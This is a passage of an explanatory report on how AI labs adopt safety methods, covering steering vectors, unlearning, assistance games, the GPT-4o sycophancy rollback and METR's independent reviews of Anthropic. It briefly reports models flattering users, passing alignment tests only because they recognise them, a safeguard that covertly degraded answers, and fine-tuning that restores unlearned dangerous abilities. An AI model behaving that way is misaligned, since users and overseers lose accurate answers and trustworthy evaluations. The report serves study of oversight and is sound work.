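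Labs may not keep using probes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026, in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of a conversation just after it responds. Like probes, this takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic uses it as an extra layer of defence, since it can't stop an answer the model has already given. But it should improve as Claude does, without anyone training a probe. Similarly, better prompting of a better model ended the steering project at Google DeepMind.

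### Steering vectors

A steering vector, *v*, is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations at some layer while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + *c* × *v*

The number *c* sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. The model's weights stay the same. In the simplest method, researchers run a model on pairs of desired and undesired answers and use the average difference between the two sets of activations as the vector. By 2023 several groups had shown that such vectors could shift the mood, topic or truthfulness of a language model's output.

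This method worked on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not work on Gemini 1.5. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Steering Gemini Using BiDPO Vectors*, therefore used a method that Cao and colleagues had published in 2024, which finds the vector by training. Turner had co-written one of the 2023 demonstrations of steering, so steering had an advocate inside the company.

Cao and colleagues adapted DPO. Their method freezes the model and adjusts only the vector. Each training example has a prompt, a desired answer and an undesired one. For each example, *d* is either +1 or −1, and the loss is:

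loss = −log σ(*d* × *m*)

Here *m* is DPO's scaled margin. The unsteered model is the reference, and the model with *d* × *v* added to its activations replaces the model being trained. Training changes the vector so that adding it (*d* = +1) favours the desired answer and subtracting it (*d* = −1) favours the undesired one, so a single vector works in both directions. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 15 points, compared with about 3 for the averaging method.

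If this worked on Gemini, the more truthful model would give better feedback when a developer used it to train other models. A steering vector is also much smaller than a LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. On a 50-layer model, a LoRA of a common size has about 12,800 times as many parameters. Turner and Kurzeja hoped that a developer could make a vector quickly enough to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak.

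Researchers trained vectors on 256 TruthfulQA questions and compared them with a LoRA trained on the same questions and with a prompt that listed all 256 questions and their answers.

| Method | First version of Gemini 1.5 Flash | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | about 75% | 75% |
| Prompt with 256 examples | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

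On the first version, steering gained 16 points and prompting only 4. Training on a single question was enough to gain more than 10 points. Another group at the company, which had a use for the method, strongly preferred the steered model to one given written instructions.

The advantage disappeared with the second version, even though the steering vector worked about as well as before. The new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so prompting gained 20 points, up from 4. The internal client now strongly preferred written instructions. The researchers also rated free-form answers without knowing which model had written them, and found that steering made the answers slightly worse.

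Another encouraging result, on HaluEval, came from reversed labels. The benchmark tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, and steering had appeared to raise one score from 25% to 56%. The team then found that the answer marked correct was wrong for every question. At best, the vectors had left performance unchanged. Turner and Kurzeja also concluded that the multiple-choice versions of HaluEval and TruthfulQA were poor tests, and that the vector might have led the model to detect simple patterns in TruthfulQA's questions.

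They ended the project. Turner called the result "largely negative" but still thought that steering had targeted uses.

In a forum post about the project, Turner credited Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had been sceptical of steering and had predicted the outcome better. The case shows that an academic method can lose to a simpler alternative even when it has a well-informed supporter inside a lab, full access to the model and a willing internal client. The team spent much of its time on a gap that closed when the next model arrived, and they wrote that they could have saved that time by noticing how poorly the first version learned from examples.

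### Later uses of steering

Researchers outside Google also became more cautious about steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes early optimism that faded as studies found steering unreliable. It reports that a steering vector tends to work better when the activations for desired and undesired answers are clearly separated, which could help developers predict whether a vector will fail before using it.

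Labs have used steering in testing. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated before releasing the model. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, weakening that recognition may reveal how it would behave otherwise. Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* proposes using similar internal representations to monitor changes in a model's character and to prevent unwanted traits from developing during training. None of this counts as adoption, though the research on training comes close.

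Anthropic came closer still in June 2026, when the original system card for Claude Fable 5 described a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. The safeguard would quietly make Claude less effective at such work, through "methods such as" changes to the prompt, steering vectors or a light form of fine-tuning (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It is unclear from the wording whether steering was in use or was only one of the options.

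Researchers objected to a model that would give worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic apologizes for one of the guardrails on its Fable 5 model*. Two days after the card's release, a revised version described a classifier that hands the request to an older Claude model instead. Because the objection was to the secrecy, the episode is not evidence that steering failed technically. It suggests that steering is most useful to a company for making a model worse at something. This is easier than making a model more truthful, and steering does not have to beat a good prompt to do it.

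### Machine unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a developer might want a model that can teach biology but can't help make a pathogen more dangerous. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that 10 to 50 people worked on unlearning full-time. Funders included Google and Microsoft Research.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a well-known method that fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal states on text about dangerous subjects while keeping them nearly unchanged on ordinary text. The method lowered the score of Zephyr, the early DPO model, on questions related to biological weapons from about 64% to 31% (guessing would give 25%), with little loss of general knowledge.

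But a model that fails to answer may still hold the knowledge in its weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) showed that fine-tuning a model on just ten unrelated examples after unlearning recovered most of its dangerous abilities. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. Unlearning probably changes how the model reaches the knowledge but leaves most of it in place, so a small further change can restore access.

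*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reasonably objects that some of these tests can teach the model the information it is supposed to have lost. That could happen when researchers fine-tune the model on dangerous text, but fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples can't teach it virology.

Developers can instead keep the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than unlearned models had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt.

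The labs say more about filtering than about unlearning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes filters that reduce personal information in the training data and classifiers that help keep out harmful content. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 also mentions filtering and classification, but doesn't specify whether they target dangerous knowledge. The card's account of training doesn't mention unlearning, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so Anthropic may still have used the method.

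Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer classifiers, which can block one customer and let another through. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, and vetted partners get Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted so that they can use its skills in cybersecurity or biology. If Anthropic deleted those skills from the weights, it could not offer them to these partners.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the formal idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine, who share the same reward. The human knows what the reward is and the machine does not. Both try to maximise:

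expected sum over time of γᵗ × R(*s*, *h*, *a*; θ)

In this formula, *s* is the state of the world at time *t*, *h* is the human's action, *a* is the machine's action, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it observes the human. It therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because both help it earn the reward.

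*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers, applied this reasoning to a machine that a person can switch off. Suppose the machine assigns its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets a well-informed person decide, the person will allow the plan only when it is good, which raises the expected value to 6. The machine loses this reason to defer if it is certain about the person's preferences, or if the person often decides badly.

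The theory defines what a good assistant would do but gives no ready way to train a language model to do it. A developer would need a list of the preferences users might have, a probability for each, and a model of how a person with given preferences writes and reacts. The developer would then have to compute a good strategy for a long conversation in which the machine stays uncertain about those preferences. RLHF avoids these difficulties by treating a single reward model as roughly correct.

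Researchers have made progress on the computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. People needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. But a program can describe a Minecraft goal exactly, as an arrangement of blocks, and what someone wants from a conversation is much harder to describe that way.

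The labs know about the idea, since Dragan now works at Google DeepMind. A lab could train a model to ask clarifying questions without solving an assistance game, so behavior that matches the theory's recommendations is not evidence that the developer used the theory.

### Four features compared

The table compares these methods and DPO on four features that could explain why a lab adopts a method.

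| Method | Fits the existing pipeline | Beats a simple baseline on the current model | Cheap to run | Meets a need the company already has | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes, uses the same preference pairs as RLHF | Mixed results against PPO | Yes | Yes, preference training | Meta and many open developers adopted it; most leading recipes now omit it |
| Activation probes | Yes, read states the model computes anyway | Roughly equal to a prompted model, better in a cascade | Yes | Yes, blocking misuse | In use at Google and OpenAI |
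| Steering vectors | Partly, need changes to how the model runs | No, on the second Gemini 1.5 | Yes | Partly, prompting met the same need | Dropped in the Gemini project; used in tests |
| Machine unlearning | Yes, an extra round of fine-tuning | No, filtering withstood more fine-tuning | Yes | Partly, filters and classifiers meet it too | Little |
| Assistance games | No | Untested on frontier language models | No | Unclear | Little |

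Comparing each method with a simple baseline helps explain why probes succeeded and steering vectors didn't, even though both take similarly little compute. Probes don't clearly beat a prompted model on accuracy, but they come close with a tiny fraction of the compute, which matters to a company that has to check every request. Steering had to compete with prompting, which also took little compute and didn't require access to the model's internal states.

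Labs can also adopt a costly method if they need it enough, as Anthropic did with its first constitutional classifiers. A method can also lose much of its appeal over time, as DPO did once labs had built reinforcement learning systems for reasoning.

This pattern is based on five methods, and it is easy to find features that fit when you already know which methods the labs adopted. Another reader might also judge several entries in the table differently. A better test would score methods on the four features at publication, then check a few years later which ones the labs had adopted.

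## Independent testing when researcher and deployer are one organisation

When a lab moves a method into its models within weeks, nobody else has much time to test whether it works. In medicine, some of the delay between research and practice exists to allow such testing. If checks by regulators and independent researchers stop treatments that don't work, part of this translational gap protects patients, and an industry that closed the gap completely would lose that protection.

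### Treatments that later trials overturned

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, looking for medical practices that offer no net benefit. They found 363 articles that tested an established standard of care, and in 146 of these (40%) the results contradicted the practice. They call such a result a medical reversal.

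This doesn't mean that 40% of medicine is useless, because researchers are more likely to retest a practice they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. But doctors were using each of the contradicted practices when the evidence against it appeared.

The reversals therefore only partly support the case for independent testing. Later trials exposed the mistaken practices, but regulators, guideline bodies and clinicians had already accepted them. One reason is that many practices become standard on weak evidence. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, a later review that draws on the same data, only 11% of the guidance from two American heart organisations rested on level A evidence, the strongest grade, and 48% rested on level C, the weakest.

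Doctors may also be slow to abandon a practice after research discredits it. Daniel Niven, an intensive care physician, writes in University Affairs' *Closing the 17-year gap between scientific evidence and patient care* that abandoning a practice may take even longer than adopting one. For example, research found that stents worked no better than medication alone for patients with narrowed coronary arteries but minimal symptoms, and that bone cement relieved pain from spinal fractures in people with osteoporosis no better than usual care, yet some doctors still used both. Niven gives no figures for the delay, so this is better evidence that discredited practices persist than that abandoning them takes longer than adopting good ones.

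Most of the testing of a new drug comes before the successful trial from which the usual 17-year delay is counted. That delay protects patients only when another trial overturns the first one in the meantime.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was worrying to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the intended ones.

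The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI uses many reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ai2 later had a similar problem with Olmo 3, when the better of two fine-tuned models performed worse than the other after DPO.

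Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test datasets, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product in live use. The model did well on the datasets, and the users seemed to like it. But none of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test was badly suited to finding it because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model that learned to win approval by agreeing with people could do well in both training and the test.

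Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The company was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet built that work into its release process.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could tell from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

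ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one training error could reach a very large number of people in two days, whereas a bad medical practice has to spread from clinician to clinician. Central control also let OpenAI correct the error quickly, because it could replace the model for everyone without persuading anyone to give it up. A hospital system that wants to stop using an unnecessary stent has to persuade its clinicians.

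OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery quickly, partly because users could see it in the answers. Users could not have seen Anthropic accidentally training against its models' chains of thought. OpenAI also ran GPT-4o on its own servers, so it could withdraw the faulty version. A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back from people who have downloaded them.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. An independent tester might not have stopped the April update, though. OpenAI brings in outside testers for frontier models and risky new products, but it expected this update to be fairly subtle. Its own staff came closest to catching the fault.

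### The conflict-of-interest argument

An outside reviewer with the power to delay the update might have taken the testers' doubts more seriously, having nothing to gain from an early release. The general argument for such a reviewer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company and its staff gain from releasing a model sooner, while other people bear much of the risk.
2. Evidence about a model's safety is ambiguous enough for those interests to affect how people read it.
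3. When one company develops a safety method, tests it and deploys it, it doesn't have to convince anyone who lacks those interests.
4. So mistakes that favour release are more likely to survive than they would be under independent testing.

The incentives in the first premise are real, but not all of them favour speed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophic loss of control over AI but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster. Companies also have something to lose if their models misbehave, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Cotra also has an interest in the question, as a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and would have more work if companies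 opened up to outside investigators.

The second premise is easier to defend. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them, as largely happened with Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's blackmail tests.

Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models illustrate how much depends on judgment. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of the company's February report about AI automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions made the results weak evidence about risk.

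The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it would have left readers less concerned than the private version.

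METR disagreed with Anthropic on a related point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These disagreements show that a company and an outsider can read the same evidence differently, but not that commercial interests caused the difference.

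AI differs most from medicine on the third premise. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug, but frontier labs have considerable freedom to choose who tests their models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

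Together the premises make the conclusion plausible, but they don't show how many errors independent testing would prevent. The reversals in medicine are a reason not to expect too much, since many practices that were later abandoned had become standard even though researchers, regulators and clinicians were separate.

The main reply is that staff have access and knowledge that outsiders lack. An employee can find out which reward signals changed, examine the model's internal states and retrain it without a suspect component. An impartial outsider who can only send prompts may still miss the problem, as one team did in the exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe.

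Staff access to the company's systems is a strong reason for staff to do much of the testing, but a weaker reason for letting them alone judge the results, because a company can share that access. Anthropic has accepted part of this point. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR and sets the goal of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

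### Testing by a rival

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried another way of bringing in outsiders by testing each other's models for alignment problems in a pilot exercise. Arb Research lists a report from each company among its outputs for the year.

A rival AI company has the expertise to run difficult tests and no commercial reason to overlook a competitor's faults. But two companies that test each other may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, and both benefit if the public believes AI is safe. They may also miss the same problems if they train and test their models in similar ways.

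Access is another difficulty. Cotra writes that companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately with competitors. A rival is therefore better placed to find faults that appear in a model's answers than faults visible only in the training data or reward signals. In the case of the GPT-4o update, a rival could have measured the flattery but probably could not have traced it to the new reward.

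### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic have used more of the company's private information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

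METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was much more ambitious. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

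Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other analyses of the same scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The redacted evidence could have helped readers decide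 whether METR was right to settle on a figure near two.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This could be a safety concern, since publishing a way to accelerate AI research might increase the risks that METR was assessing. Removing the information also gives Anthropic a commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more.

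The dispute has since reached the British Parliament. In a letter of 4 December to the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted assessment but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Confidential disclosure would address the concern about helping competitors and let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence.

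Greater access may have led to more redactions. The October reviewers saw only a risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. The November team saw much more sensitive material, so it had more information that Anthropic did not want published. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Redactions on this scale make it difficult for them to tell, however good METR's work was.

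METR also depends on the companies it assesses. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free tokens that the company supplied. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence, but a regulator with a legal right to the data could do so without risking its access.

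The assessment also provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's alignment methods work, because it was about the speed of research. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped show how much of its research goes into alignment. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Outsiders have examined safeguards more directly at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

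Regular independent testing would bring back some of the delay that in-house research avoids. METR's assessment took over eleven weeks, while most in-house alignment methods with a documented history reached a released model within about four months of publication. A review of that length before every release would add substantially to that time, though it would still be short compared with the roughly year and a half that American drugs spent between application and approval in the figures Morris and colleagues collected. The delay would be easiest to justify for changes whose faults users can't see or a company can't undo. For a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, a specific test before release and a quick way to restore the previous model might achieve most of the benefit with much less delay.
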